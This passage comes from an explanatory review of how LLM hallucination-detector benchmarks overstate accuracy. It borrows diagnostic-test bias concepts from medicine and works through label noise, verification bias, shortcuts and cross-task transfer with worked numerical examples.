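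Pairing also fixes prevalence at 50%. In another part of HaluEval, human annotators found hallucinations in 977 of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, or 19.5%. Prevalence is probably even lower in typical use, because Li, Cheng and colleagues kept the queries on which three ChatGPT responses differed most. In the earlier worked example, a drop in prevalence from 50% to 20% cut PPV from 89% to 67%.

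Accuracy is just as hard to compare between test sets with different proportions of hallucinated answers. Ravi and colleagues report that GPT-4o classified 84.3% of answers correctly on each of two parts of HaluBench. In the part based on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, half the answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 50%. The other part came from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses to supplied documents and data. Only 160 of its 900 answers contained hallucinations, so the same detector would have scored 82.2%.

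A designer can balance a dataset without changing its spectrum by dropping correct answers at random, which leaves the remaining ones as varied as before. Writing an error for every question changes the spectrum because it puts errors on questions that the model would have answered correctly.

### Refusals and ambiguous answers

Language models sometimes decline to answer, and benchmarks treat these refusals differently. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues label them as abstentions and exclude them from scoring. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counts them as hallucinations. A developer might reasonably count them as acceptable, since "I don't know" makes no false claim.

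In an invented example, a model gives 600 correct answers, 250 wrong ones and 150 refusals. A detector flags 60 of the correct answers, 175 of the wrong ones and 135 of the refusals, perhaps because it responds to uncertainty.

| Treatment of refusals | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 29% | 70% | 90% | 74% |
| Counted as hallucinations | 40% | 78% | 90% | 84% |
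| Counted as acceptable | 25% | 70% | 74% | 47% |

The detector flags the same 370 outputs in every row. If the product shows warnings on refusals and users consider those warnings false alarms, the published PPV of 74% or 84% will be far too high.

Leaving out answers that annotators find ambiguous has a similar effect to leaving out unclear ultrasound scans. In the earlier example, the detector caught 88.9% of blatant errors and 31.6% of subtle ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall sensitivity is 60%. If annotators can't agree on half of the subtle errors and the benchmark's designer drops them, sensitivity rises to 70%.

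### The PARALLAX experiments

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure how much benchmark design inflates detector scores. They ran 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B across six datasets, and a few of those methods on 11 other models. They call four of the datasets "teacher-forced", meaning that the model reads a supplied answer instead of writing its own. They say the prompts for these four contain both the right and the wrong answer. Prompts built from such data don't have to include both. Li, Cheng and colleagues showed one HaluEval answer at a time, and *CHORD* (2026) hides the wrong answer and has the model write its own answer.

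Their text-only control compares the words of an answer with those of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. It uses nothing from inside the language model. They also introduced a probe, DRIFT, which applies logistic regression to the differences between activations at four upper layers. The table gives AUROCs for the control and five of the 22 methods.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
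|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | n/a | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On HaluEval, the control almost perfectly separated right from wrong answers. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that benchmark artifacts explain much of the field's reported progress.

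The control is weaker evidence than it looks because it needs the reference answer, which detectors don't have in actual use. A correct answer copied from the reference will match it perfectly, so a high score is almost guaranteed. A better control would use only a feature of the answer being tested, such as its length. Most of the 22 methods also did not benefit from whatever cue HaluEval contains. Six scored 0.86 or higher, but 15 scored between 0.43 and 0.58.

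Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all six.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| MedHallu | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Legal | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
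| RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The 30 results on a new dataset average 0.50, which is chance. But three of the six probes scored below 0.5 even on the dataset they were trained on, so they had no above-chance accuracy to lose. The three lowest scores on HaluBench, from 0.31 to 0.35, are probably too low to be chance, and suggest that those probes learned a cue that predicts the opposite label there.

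Transfer is best from HaluEval to HaluBench because about two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval itself. Ravi and colleagues built HaluBench mostly from supplied answers, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as freely generated. Only the 900 RAGTruth answers are clearly natural output. The strong HaluBench results for DRIFT and SAPLMA, which average 0.88 across 12 models, are therefore mostly results on written errors.

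Several of the paper's numbers also conflict. In the text, every method has an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the main table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. If the test used the held-out fifth of the data, about 100 answers, chance alone would produce AUROCs from roughly 0.38 to 0.62, so chance could explain the 0.39 but not the 0.78. If the 0.78 is correct, at least one method works on RAGTruth.

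DRIFT's HaluEval score is 0.96 in the main table, 0.91 in a table of statistical checks and 0.64 in the transfer table. Its score under free generation is 0.62, so the drop could be as large as 0.34 or as small as 0.02, depending on which starting figure is right. On MedHallu, DRIFT scores 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

These conflicts leave the size of the inflation very uncertain. The general warning about supplied answers is still plausible, partly because CH-Wang and colleagues found large drops in a separate experiment. The claim that every method fails on RAGTruth should be given little weight until someone explains the 0.78 figure.

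### A shortcut from pooling tasks

RAGTruth contains natural errors, but a score can still mislead if it combines the benchmark's three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news and turning structured business data into prose. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, a leading detector that estimates how much a model relies on the supplied text and how much on what it memorized. For answers from Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's AUROC on the combined test set was 0.73. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else scored 0.71.

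The rule works because the tasks have different error rates. Across the dataset, 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers contained hallucinations, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summarization. With 100 answers of each type, flagging every data-to-text answer would catch 86 of the 184 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 46.7%, and flag 14 of the 116 correct ones, a false positive rate of 12.1%.

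Because a yes-or-no rule gives only two scores, its AUROC simplifies to

AUROC = (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) / 2

which here gives (1 + 0.467 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.67. The reported 0.71 is higher because the gap between tasks was wider in the test set. The published results imply 123 wrong data-to-text answers, 52 wrong question-answering responses and 51 wrong summaries, out of 150 each. Sensitivity is then 123/226, the false positive rate is 27/224, and the AUROC is 0.712, which matches.

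ReDeEP's results within each task suggest that pooling the tasks raises its AUROC a lot, though it may not use the task as a cue. Its AUROC was 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 (worse than chance) on data-to-text, but 0.73 on the three combined. With the test-set counts above, 73% of pairs of a wrong and a correct answer come from different tasks. ReDeEP ranks about 80% of those pairs correctly, but only about 55% of pairs from the same task.

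The pattern also holds for Llama-2-13B, where the rule scored 0.81 and ReDeEP 0.82. A probe could easily learn the shortcut, since data-to-text prompts contain a distinctive computer format called JSON. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations to recognize that task, and it made no mistakes in ranking. Within single tasks, similar probes predicted hallucination with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 at their best layers, which is modest but also counts against the claim that nothing works on RAGTruth. (All of the detectors did much worse on a different dataset.)

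### False cues and missing cases

The pooled RAGTruth score is misleading because of a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the benchmark but has little or nothing to do with whether an answer is true. This differs from spectrum bias proper, which comes from leaving out hard cases, because RAGTruth does include subtle errors. The hypothetical infection study had a shortcut too. Its patients came from an ear, nose and throat clinic and its controls from an orthopedic one, so asking "Which clinic did you come from?" would have been a perfect test.

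Length and writing style can be false cues too. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length alone often matched more complex detectors on question answering. Li, Cheng and colleagues told ChatGPT that a wrong answer could be about five words longer than the right one, which might have created a length cue. *Lost in Speech* (2026) tested for a style cue by using a language model to rewrite true Russian news articles while keeping every fact. One classifier, trained on machine-written falsehoods, flagged 35% of the originals and all of the rewritten versions. Another flagged 59% of the rewritten articles but 89% of synthetic hallucinations, so it was responding at least partly to content.

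A benchmark can give the same inflated AUROC whether it leaves out subtle errors or includes them with a cue that makes them easier to detect. In the earlier example, the detector's scores averaged 2.5 for blatant errors, 0.8 for subtle errors and 0 for correct answers. A benchmark with only blatant errors gives an AUROC of 0.96. A benchmark with only subtle errors gives the same AUROC if a cue, such as machine-written style, adds 1.7 to each error's score. In both cases, the AUROC falls to 0.71 in a product that has only subtle errors and no cue.

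The remedy depends on the cause. If hard cases are merely scarce, a developer can collect more of them and reweight the results. Reweighting doesn't remove a cue that raises the scores of every type of error, so the developer has to stop that cue from predicting the label, either by scoring each task separately or by having the same model write both the right and the wrong answers. DRIFT's reported fall from 0.96 to 0.62 could involve both problems, because free generation removed the supplied answers and replaced the written errors with Llama's own. Testing the probe on another model's natural errors, with only one answer in the prompt, would help separate the two.

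## How do errors and gaps in the labels distort measured accuracy?

Even a benchmark with a realistic mix of cases can give the wrong accuracy if some of its labels are wrong or missing. Labels come from the reference standard, which for hallucinations is usually a person with limited time or another language model. Kohn and colleagues describe four ways a reference standard can distort a study of a medical test. It may be applied to only some patients, it may differ between those who test positive and those who test negative, it may depend partly on the result of the test being studied, or it may be inaccurate.

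To compare the four problems, suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. A detector flags 60 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so its true sensitivity is 60% and its true specificity is 90%. The table shows what a developer would measure in an invented example of each problem.

| Problem | What happens to the labels | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
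|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every output gets the right label | 60% | 90% |
| Partial verification | Reviewers check all flagged outputs but only a tenth of the rest | 94% | 47% |
| Differential verification | Experts check flagged outputs, and user complaints decide the rest | 86% | 90% |
| Incorporation | Reviewers see the detector's result and sometimes follow it | 71% | 92% |
| Imperfect standard | A judge model mislabels a random tenth of outputs | 35% | 89% |

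### Partial verification

Kohn and colleagues give an extreme medical example. A study of 1,366 children, all of whom had their appendix removed, reported that pain in the lower right of the abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% for appendicitis and a specificity of 5%. Surgeons rarely operate on a child without that pain, so the figures reflect how doctors choose children for surgery, not how well the pain predicts appendicitis.

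The same thing happens when reviewers check every output that a detector flags but few of the others. In the example, they check all 150 flagged outputs and a random 10% of the 850 unflagged ones.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 85 |

A developer who counts only the reviewed outputs gets a sensitivity of 60/64, or 94%, and a specificity of 81/171, or 47%. Sensitivity is too high because the count omits 36 of the 40 missed errors, and specificity is too low because the count also omits 729 correct outputs that the detector did not flag.

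The biostatistical correction for this problem, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, starts from the quantities that partial review leaves intact. Among flagged outputs, 60 of 150 are wrong, which is the true proportion. Among unflagged outputs, 4 of the 85 reviewed are wrong, and because the sample was random, that proportion should hold for all 850. Scaling each group back up to its full size gives

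flagged and wrong = 150 × 60/150 = 60

unflagged and wrong = 850 × 4/85 = 40

so sensitivity is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, and specificity is (850 − 40)/900, or 90%.

The correction assumes that, among outputs with the same detector result, the chance of review doesn't depend on whether the output is wrong. Random sampling guarantees this, but selecting outputs through user complaints doesn't, because people complain mostly about wrong outputs. If the 85 unflagged outputs had come from complaints and 20 of them had been wrong, the correction would produce estimates of 200 missed errors and 23% sensitivity. When reviewers favor certain topics, a developer can apply the correction within each topic, provided that outputs within a topic are chosen effectively at random.

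A random sample can also be too small to measure sensitivity precisely. Finding 4 errors in 85 outputs is compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 12%. The detector's sensitivity would be about 84% at the lower error rate and about 38% at the higher one.

Deployed systems often have the most extreme form of this bias, because companies install detectors so that reviewers need to check only the flagged outputs. Every known error is then one that the detector caught, so measured sensitivity is 100% no matter how many errors it missed. Measured specificity is 0%, because the only correct outputs on record are false alarms. The developer learns only the PPV, here 40%. Using these records to compare detectors also favors the existing one over any replacement, because they don't include the errors that it missed and a new detector might catch.

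Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, treat selective review of model outputs as a case of the problem Begg and Greenes described. They also give bounds on what the labels alone can establish when some outputs are unlabeled. In the example, if reviewers check only alerts, the 850 unflagged outputs could be all wrong or all correct, so sensitivity could be anything from 7% (60 of 910) to 100%.

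### Differential verification

Doctors often can't justify giving everyone the definitive test, so they use a gentler check on people who seem healthy. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 958 adults that asked whether being unable to straighten the elbow fully predicts a fracture. All 647 people who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray, but only 58 of the 311 who could straighten it had one. The researchers followed up the other 253 to see whether they developed problems. The X-rays showed fractures in 2 of the 58 (about 3.5%), while only 3 of the 253 had problems later. Kohn and colleagues estimate that follow-up missed about six fractures, and that counting these people as healthy inflated both sensitivity and specificity.

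A company might have experts check each alert against a search engine and rely on user complaints to find errors in everything else. Suppose the detector catches 60 errors and misses 40, and users notice only 10 of those it missed. The other 30 count as correct outputs, so measured sensitivity rises from 60% to 60/70, or 86%. Specificity barely changes, because 30 outputs are few compared with the 900 that are actually correct.

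The bias can also run in the opposite direction. According to Kohn and colleagues, this happens when a disease becomes detectable only during follow-up. For example, an agent might book a hotel for the wrong week. An expert who reads the trajectory that day could easily miss the mistake, but the traveler will discover it on arrival. If the detector flags the booking and the expert approves it, a correct alert counts as a false alarm. If the detector doesn't flag it and the traveler complains, the booking counts as a missed error. The detector then appears to raise more false alarms and miss a larger share of errors than it really does.

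### Incorporation

Incorporation bias arises when the people diagnosing a disease use the result of the test being evaluated. In the emergency-room study of BNP and heart failure, two cardiologists made the final diagnosis from each patient's chart without seeing the BNP result, but they did see the chest X-ray. In the study's results, an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size.

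Reviewers who see a detector's highlights are in the same position as the cardiologists. In the example, suppose the reviewers label 18 of the 90 falsely flagged outputs "wrong" because of the alerts, and label 8 of the 40 missed errors "correct" because there was no alert. The detector has then flagged 78 of the 110 outputs labeled "wrong", a sensitivity of 71%, and its measured specificity rises to 818/890, or 92%. A more direct form of the problem occurs when the same language model labels the benchmark and is tested on it as a detector.

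Hiding the detector's results from reviewers prevents this bias. If reviewers have already seen them, the direction of the bias can still be informative. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of X-rays for finding faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The neurosurgeons had used the X-rays in reaching their diagnoses, which should have inflated sensitivity, but sensitivity was still inadequate. The study was therefore good evidence that a normal X-ray can't rule out a fault. Similarly, if a detector misses many errors even when its alerts influenced the labels, it probably misses more than the measurement shows.

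### Imperfect reference standards

The reference standard can be wrong even when everyone gets the same check and nobody sees the test result. The effect on measured accuracy depends on whether the reference standard and the test make the same mistakes.

If labeling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's mistakes, the detector usually looks less accurate than it is. Suppose a judge model labels all 1,000 outputs and mislabels a random 10%, whether or not the detector flagged them. It marks 90 of the 900 correct outputs as wrong. The detector flagged only 9 of those 90, so the other 81 look like missed errors. In total, the judge marks 180 outputs as wrong, of which the detector flagged 63, so measured sensitivity falls from 60% to 35%. The drop is this large because true errors are rare, so half of the outputs the judge marks as wrong are actually correct.

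If the test and the reference standard tend to make the same mistakes, the test can look better than it is. Kohn and colleagues consider this the more common situation and give whooping cough as an example. Among 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 had the infection, but the traditional reference standard, a bacterial culture, was positive in only 8. A genetic test was positive in 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. When measured against the culture, its sensitivity appeared to be 62.5% (5 of 8), because infections detectable by one test were more likely to be detectable by the other.

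Label errors change the observed AUROC in a predictable way if they are independent of the detector's scores, given whether each output is truly wrong or correct. This means that, among truly wrong outputs, those the labeler missed have the same score distribution as those it caught, and likewise for correct outputs. Let PPV_label be the share of outputs labelled wrong that really are wrong, and NPV_label the share of outputs labelled correct that really are correct. The observed AUROC is the probability that a random output labelled wrong scores higher than a random output labelled correct. Each of the two labels can be accurate or mistaken, so there are four kinds of pair.

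| Output labelled "wrong" is really | Output labelled "correct" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | PPV_label × NPV_label | AUROC_true |
| Wrong | Wrong | PPV_label × (1 − NPV_label) | 0.5 |
| Correct | Correct | (1 − PPV_label) × NPV_label | 0.5 |
| Correct | Wrong | (1 − PPV_label) × (1 − NPV_label) | 1 − AUROC_true |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding the rows and simplifying gives

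AUROC_observed = 0.5 + (PPV_label + NPV_label − 1) × (AUROC_true − 0.5)

The bracket equals 1 when the labels are perfect, so the measured AUROC matches the true one, and 0 when the labels are assigned at random, so every detector scores 0.5. For the judge in the example, PPV_label is 90/180, or 0.5, and NPV_label is 810/820, or 0.988, so the bracket is 0.488. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then have a measured AUROC of 0.70.

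*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability p: the observed AUROC is (1 − 2p) × AUROC_true + p. The two formulas agree when half of the outputs are wrong. When only 10% are wrong, the simpler formula would give 0.82 in this example, which greatly understates the drop in AUROC.

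Random label errors pull every detector's measured accuracy toward 0.5 but, apart from chance, don't change how the detectors rank. Errors that depend on the output can change the ranking. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much by searching for the marking rule that most favored each method. A method that uses only the least probable token in an answer ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time when marks were averaged over several judge models, and 50% of the time under the rule that most favored it. Answer length, included as a crude baseline, rose from 31% to 56%.

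### An audit of labels for long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers, and checked the quality of their labels unusually carefully. To create the labels, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web, picked out short spans of text and marked each as "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two counted as hallucinations.

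In one check, a person who couldn't see Claude's labels researched 50 of the spans and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In another, a language model reworded Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 factual errors into 100 samples. Claude found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly rejected 15.8% of the spans it picked out from unaltered text. Obeso and colleagues write that such labeling errors set an upper limit on performance.

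The formula gives a value for that ceiling. If half of the spans are wrong,

PPV_label = 0.806 / (0.806 + 0.158) = 0.836

NPV_label = 0.842 / (0.842 + 0.194) = 0.813

so the bracket is 0.649. A perfect detector, with a true AUROC of 1, would score 0.5 + 0.649 × 0.5, or 0.82. This is about the highest ceiling that any prevalence allows, and if only 20% of spans are wrong, it drops to 0.75. Yet Obeso and colleagues report about 0.90 for their best probes on long answers. Either the label errors are not independent of the probe's scores, or the audit's error rates don't apply to the spans that were scored.

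The missed errors explain part of the gap. Whenever Claude marked a span that contained an inserted error, it gave the right label, in 729 cases out of 729. It apparently never marked the other 175 errors at all. Obeso and colleagues compute AUROC only on marked spans, so a similar error in a real answer would drop out of the test instead of counting as correct text. If every wrong span in the test has the right label and only the 15.8% of false accusations remain, the ceiling rises to 0.93 when half of the marked spans are wrong. A score of 0.90 is then possible, but it would require a true AUROC of about 0.96. (The dropped errors also cause a form of partial verification, because a probe loses nothing by missing an error that Claude overlooked.)

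Dependent errors are another likely cause. Claude's instructions were to be skeptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" when it couldn't confirm one, so it will have rejected some true claims that are hard to look up. A probe trained on those labels can learn to treat obscure details as suspicious, which will raise its score on test labels from the same source. A probe that copied Claude's judgments exactly would have an AUROC of 1.0, however many of those judgments were wrong. Obeso and colleagues also scored their probes on labels from Claude Opus 4 for 224 answers and got slightly higher AUROCs (0.94 instead of 0.93 for the larger of two models). This is weak evidence that the errors are independent, because two Claude models that search the web are likely to have trouble with the same claims.

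The audit might also misstate how noisy the labels are on real answers. Obeso and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia facts are easier to check than real hallucinations, in which case the real labels are worse and the puzzle is harder to explain. But they asked for subtle errors, and a paper that doesn't exist may be easier to catch than a date that is off by a year, so the real labels could instead be better. The check on 50 spans did use real answers, but the sample is so small that the true agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The ceiling on the score would equal the rate of agreement if the person was always right, half of the spans were wrong and both kinds of mistake were equally common. At 92% agreement, a probe could then score 0.90, but only if it was nearly perfect.

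Researchers could separate these explanations by collecting spans on which careful human reviewers overrule Claude and checking whether the probe's predictions match Claude's labels or the reviewers'. If they mostly match Claude's, the errors are dependent. For now, it is safer to read 0.90 as agreement with Claude's labels than as agreement with the truth.

### When true details count as hallucinations

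A careful, consistent labeler can also measure the wrong thing. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this in open-domain question answering, where questions can be on any subject, using datasets with short reference answers. Suppose a model is asked what color the sky is on a clear day and answers "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean", while the reference answer is "Blue". A labeler who looks for support in the reference will call the extra detail a hallucination, but one who looks for false statements will not.

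Three small models each answered the same 300 questions, drawn from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labelled all 900 answers, counting an answer as wrong only if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim, and found 45% wrong. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271.

Valjakka and colleagues then compared these labels with labels from seven language models, which judged the answers under two main instructions. The strict instruction was to mark an answer as wrong if it contained any claim that the reference didn't support. The factual instruction was to look for contradictions and specific false details. The table combines the researchers' counts for the three answering models. The last column uses the AUROC formula to calculate the highest score a perfect detector could get on each set of labels if the label errors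 were independent of the detector's scores.

| Source of labels | Correct answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked correct | Ceiling on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, strict | 76% | 1% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 15% | 12% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5-mini, strict | 51% | 4% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual | 12% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 17% | 11% | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual | 11% | 14% | 0.87 |
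| Llama-3-8B, factual | 5% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 13% | 49% | 0.73 |
| Entailment model, strict | 94% | 1% | 0.65 |

GPT-5.4 applied the strict instruction literally and rejected three quarters of the correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied it more loosely. A more capable judge therefore does not necessarily produce better labels unless the instruction matches what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The small Llama judge made the opposite error, accepting most wrong answers under the factual instruction.

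Two further experiments support the idea that extra details cause most of the cases in which correct answers are marked wrong. In the first, Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from answers and judged them again under the strict instruction. The share of correct answers marked wrong fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. After the change, 45 correct answers were no longer marked wrong and 4 others newly were, which implies that the experiment included about 138 correct answers. The second experiment tested whether the factual instruction worked better only because it was longer and more structured, and found that the difference came from the definition of an error rather than the length of the prompt. GPT-5-mini marked 53% of correct answers wrong under a short strict instruction and 64% under a detailed one, compared with 12% and 11% under short and detailed factual instructions.

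This problem affects published results. Valjakka and colleagues list several studies of detectors that labelled answers by comparing them with a reference. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, labelled sentence-length answers by asking GPT-4 whether each one meant the same as the expected answer. Labels like these can also break the independence assumption. Longer answers are more likely to contain true details that the reference lacks, so a strict labeller tends to reject them. A detector that simply gives longer answers higher risk scores will then look more accurate than it is.

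Label quality also varied with length, so a drop in measured accuracy on longer text can come partly from label errors. The three best judges, all using the factual instruction, disagreed with the main human annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Some of the disagreement may come from the annotator's mistakes, since longer answers are harder for people to check too. If these figures were rates of random label error and half of the answers were wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 at every length would score about 0.86 on the short answers and 0.75 on the long ones.

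### Correcting for noisy or selective review

When a judge's error rates are known, a developer can partly undo the damage. Choi and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests in 1978. In terms of wrong outputs, it is

true share wrong = (share marked wrong − judge's false positive rate) / (judge's sensitivity − judge's false positive rate)

Choi and colleagues use the formula to estimate a model's accuracy, but applying it separately to flagged and unflagged outputs also gives a detector's accuracy. The judge that mislabels a random tenth of the 1,000 outputs marks 63 of the 150 flagged ones as wrong, or 42%. The corrected share is (0.42 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 40%, which means 60 wrong outputs. Among the 850 unflagged outputs, the judge marks 117 as wrong, or 13.8%, which the formula corrects to 4.7%, or 40 outputs. The detector therefore flagged 60 of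 the 100 wrong outputs, which returns its sensitivity to 60%.

This correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so it doesn't fix dependent errors. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the judge's assumed false positive rate can also distort the result. If the developer assumes 12% when the true rate is 10%, the corrected sensitivity comes out at 75% instead of 60%.

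Measuring the judge's error rates requires human labels, and may take more of them than the judge saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, in 56 pairings. They calculated how many human labels it would take to estimate the answering model's accuracy to the same precision with and without the judge. Even ignoring the cost of running the judge, it saved labels in only 6 pairings, and in none on a second benchmark that included images. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but measuring its error rates would take four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of the answers directly.

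Human reviewers make mistakes too. The two annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study disagreed on 29 of 300 answers. One of them must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 4.8%. Choi and colleagues apply the same correction to human reviewers, but it requires each reviewer's sensitivity and false positive rate, which might be estimated from cases that experts have settled. If researchers don't know these rates, they generally can't determine the true error rate from one label per output, however many outputs the reviewers label.

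Ielanskyi and colleagues take a cheaper approach, computing a detector's AUROC separately against each judge's labels and averaging the results. As a rule of thumb, they find that using four judges halves the standard deviation due to the choice of judge. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that differ between judges but not of those they share, so a panel given the strict instruction would still reject many true elaborations.

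Other methods determine which cases people should review. Choi and colleagues sort outputs by the model's stated confidence, review a random sample at each level and weight the results by the number of outputs at that level. This extends the logic of Begg and Greenes from two groups to several and doesn't require the stated confidence to be accurate. With 200 labels, its estimates of GPT-5.5's accuracy, known to be 80.5%, were typically off by about 2.5 percentage points.

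*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) instead directs reviewers to the cases where a judge is hardest to trust. The judge picks the better of two answers. Starting from a few choices that people have verified, AURA estimates how likely a person is to agree with each of the others, adjusts the estimates using similar cases, and sends the uncertain cases to people. It then repeats the process with the new labels. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewing time to correct labels, but the reviewed cases are not typical. Calculating the judge's accuracy from them alone would bring back partial verification bias, so measuring accuracy still requires a separate random sample.

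## How much accuracy is lost when a detector moves between tasks?

A detector can do worse on a new task because errors there are harder for any detector to find, or because what it learned applies only to its old task. Suppose a probe trained on trivia has an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.60 on questions about contracts, while a probe trained on contract questions scores 0.75 on them. Of the 0.25 drop, 0.10 comes from the difficulty of the new task and 0.15 is the transfer loss, which comes from moving the probe. Retraining on labelled contract questions could recover only the 0.15. Researchers can't tell how much of a drop is recoverable unless they also refit the detector on the new task.

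### Do probes find the same signal in every task?

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe worked fairly well on a topic left out of its training. Later results were less encouraging, according to the literature review in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment in 2024 and lost roughly 20% of the accuracy when they added negations to the statements. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained probes on a wide variety of question-answering datasets and found that they failed to generalize to the others.

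The probes' weights may explain the loss of accuracy. A logistic probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the risk score depends on how far an activation lies along that direction. If a language model represented truth the same way in every task, probes trained on trivia and on arithmetic should find similar directions. Researchers compare the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

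Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven datasets, using answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes for three datasets that test factual recall worked on one another's questions, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly did not transfer. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Pairs with higher cosine similarity transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

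The title's word "orthogonal" is too strong for these results. Each activation contains 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.3 would suggest that two probes share some signal. Low similarity doesn't rule out a shared signal, because many of the numbers in an activation are correlated and probes with different weights can produce similar scores. The failures to transfer are better evidence that the probes differ than the cosine similarities are.

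How well a probe transfers also depends on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were nearly perfect on simple factual statements from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of those statements, the probes for layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked almost every pair of true and false statements backward. Perhaps the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "capital of France" but not yet the effect of the word "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

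*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found mixed transfer between tasks in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on a kind of lying that the paper calls "expectation-inverted" had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the same five types. Reversing their output would give 0.72, so these probes did detect a relevant signal, but a developer would need labels from the new task to know to reverse the scores.

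### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues fitted detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short Wikipedia passages. They also report results for some detectors fitted directly on SQuAD, so the loss from transfer can be separated from the difficulty of SQuAD itself. The table gives the values they list as AUROCs for Llama-2-7B. The third detector uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into parts that people may find easier to interpret.

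| Detector | Fitted and tested on RAGTruth | Fitted on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Fitted and tested on SQuAD |
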